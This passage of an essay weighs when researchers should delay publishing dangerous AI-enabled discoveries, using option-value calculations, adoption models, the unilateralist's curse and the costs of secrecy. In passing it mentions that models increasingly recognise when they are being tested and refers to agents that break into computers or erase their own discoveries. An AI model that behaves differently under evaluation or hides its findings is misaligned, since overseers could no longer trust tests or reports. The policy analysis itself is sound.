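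| Years since discovery | Benefit of publishing | Harm that publishing adds | Chance of harmful use that justifies another year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 600 | above 2% |
| 1 | 90 | 232 | above 7% |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | above 51% |
| 3 | 70 | 35 | none |

On these figures, waiting a year or two is fairly easy to justify, but waiting a third year is not. If the likely attackers are amateurs who would never find the knowledge themselves, the threshold stays at about 2% every year.

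These calculations are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. In one of the few real attempts to measure quasi-option value, for forests in Costa Rica, that value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. An author who estimates the possible harm at 600 when it is really 60 makes a bigger mistake than one who ignores the value of waiting.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

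The author in the illustration can learn of a harmful use without publishing, perhaps because someone else misuses a similar tool. If nothing they could learn during the delay would change their mind, waiting has no quasi-option value.

Economists disagree about how people learn of AI's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how fast industries should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. They assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however widely they use the technology, so each year without a disaster lowers their estimate of the risk. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it will take two years to arrive on average. After two years without a disaster, they should put the chance at about 8%. The best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up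 later.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, if the damage it could do is large and grows with its abilities. This is because the possible damage also grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come. Their result is close to a formal version of the argument for caution, though it concerns adoption by industries, not publication. It also depends on people noticing the harm, which they might not do with a secret attack on encryption.

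Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that people discover only through real use. Suppose a tool provides benefits worth 1 a year, causes 3 in damage a year if it turns out to be harmful, and has a 40% chance of being harmful. Using it for one year loses 0.2 on average. But that year reveals whether the tool is safe, and if it is, people can use it again. If next year's benefits count for 90% as much as this year's, the 60% chance of a safe second year adds 0.54, which outweighs the first year's expected loss and makes the tool worth trying.

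The trial is worthwhile because people can stop using a tool that proves harmful. Gans finds that caution becomes valuable again when adoption is irreversible, although a small first step can still be worth taking. This is a good reason to try a model through hosted access, which the developer can withdraw, but a poor reason to release its weights.

### Deciding for the whole field

Developers of open models can each point to the others' releases as a reason for their own. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

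The rule still lets researchers count what attackers would discover for themselves. A researcher who thinks attackers have an 80% chance of getting the knowledge anyway therefore needs to ask how they would get it. If they would work it out themselves, the researcher should wait only if the chance of a harmful use is above 33%. If they would read it in another laboratory's paper, the researcher should ignore that possibility and use the 2% threshold.

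One objection is that other groups won't follow the rule. Suppose ten laboratories can publish a dangerous result, and each independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is 89%. If one laboratory adopts the rule and never publishes, the chance falls only to 87%, compared with 67% if five adopt it and 20% if nine do. The first laboratories to follow the rule therefore give up their publications while reducing the chance of publication only slightly, and they may fall behind competitors.

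Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, reply that even a delay can help if it gives people time to build defences. Governments could also enforce restraint. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which high-risk organisations submit results to a verification authority before publishing them, while outside evaluators test models for unexplained improvements that might reveal secret research. But the paper acknowledges that researchers can't reliably predict how much a given input will improve a model, and that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Rival countries would also have to accept the inspections.

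The rule works best when only a few groups can produce a result and they can talk to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, coordinated their statement on cryptography. For a university team that could be one of fifty working on the same problem, following the rule may have no effect except to lose the team credit for the discovery.

### The unilateralist's curse

Researchers can publish too much dangerous research even if they all want to do the right thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can act alone. Each member estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the most optimistic member's estimate.

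If each of *N* researchers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful publication to be good, the chance that at least one publishes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a publication's true value is −1 and researchers' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging publication beneficial. With four researchers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Rising capability makes this problem worse if AI tools let more groups make the same discovery.

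Bostrom and colleagues suggest that researchers share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to a group decision. In the example with five researchers, a majority vote would lead to the harmful publication only about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each acted alone. American microbiologists acted together in 1974, when they suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year. But researchers can't always discuss a dangerous result widely without spreading it.

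The unilateralist's curse is milder if researchers allow for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers 15 researchers who each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a risky paper would be harmful. If they all follow their own impressions, a harmful paper has about a 99% chance of being published. But a careful researcher would realise that their choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which suggests that the others saw a problem. If everyone reasons this way, the best strategy is for those who favour the paper to publish it only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of being published, but a good one has an 18% chance of going unpublished. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so talking to colleagues helps much more than private caution.

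The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a decision. If five reviewers each have a veto and a publication's true value is +1, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. Review boards should therefore avoid requiring unanimous approval unless a mistaken release would be far worse than a mistaken refusal.

Another objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have been good for humanity overall, since past scholars were often too deferential, but they think modern science already rewards independence. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else.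 The objection is strongest for leaks that expose what an institution has done, because the insiders who would vote may be the people with something to hide. It is much weaker for publishing a method of attack, which reveals little about anyone's conduct.

### Setting norms early

Whittlestone and Ovadya argued in 2019 that if more dangerous systems were coming soon, it could be worth developing publication norms early, even if existing systems didn't need them. The work would be less valuable if dangerous systems were far off. Seven years later, companies have models that can find and exploit serious software flaws, so people who expected dangerous systems fairly soon were right.

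Crootof adds that researchers judge their own work better under principles agreed in advance. Once they have a finished result, they can see the prize, product or publicity they would gain, whereas the possible harm is distant and spread over many people. Deciding late also risks a public dispute over whether to suppress a paper, which Lewis and colleagues warn advertises it and lets attackers learn which methods experts fear. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks before research begins, though they admit this is hard for general methods with many possible uses.

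Shevlane and Dafoe, however, warn against fitting norms too closely to existing technology. A rule written in 2019 might have restricted text generators above 1.5 billion parameters. It would soon have covered many harmless models, but not agents that break into computers or erase their own discoveries. It makes more sense to agree early on who reviews a result, whom to warn and how to appeal, and to leave the technical limits open to frequent revision.

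### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy can delay the defences it is meant to allow time for. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't seem to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment, but this limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than people thought.

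Researchers can often avoid this by publishing their evidence without the tools. Liu and colleagues released their measurements of how easily people can manipulate AI search, because companies and policymakers need to know how serious the problem is, but withheld the templates for producing the misleading material. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* similarly proposes four levels of disclosure that let outsiders check a claim without necessarily getting the prompts, weights or attack details behind it. The strictest requirements would apply only to claims that inform decisions about deployment or regulation.

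Outsiders also use publications to learn what laboratories are working on and to hold them to account. If only the developer and a few officials can see the research, the public has to trust their judgement of its safety. Secrecy can also concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy companies and countries, and national rules such as those the NSA was considering could divide science further. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, warns that closed national research systems would repeat each other's work, including expensive failures.

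A company can also exaggerate a danger to protect its business. Crootof calls this the pretext problem, and suggests that companies explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can challenge weak reasons. The temptation to exaggerate may grow as AI makes more discoveries. Tomašev and colleagues note that patent offices have been reluctant to recognise AI systems as inventors, and that companies unable to patent a discovery may keep it as a trade secret. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether a company was withholding a discovery to prevent harm or to protect its business.

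Despite these drawbacks, Tomašev and colleagues argue that automated science may make unconditional openness unsustainable. They worry that AI scientists could produce dangerous knowledge quickly, and that once it spread, nobody could contain it. The worst case would be a method of mass destruction that needed only common materials. They propose that people use AI scientists for sensitive research only through monitored online services that check identities and keep detailed records. They expect this to be enforceable because AI scientists need a lot of computing power, which is easier to control than information.

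This is a strong argument against publishing everything automatically, especially in biology, where a defence may take years. But Google sells hosted access to its models, so it could profit from rules that favour it. The proposal also becomes harder to enforce as capable models get smaller. The Toronto worm's model ran on a single graphics processor, though running a worm takes far less computing power than automating a research programme. Faster science also reduces how long secrecy is useful, because other people's agents may make the same discovery within weeks.
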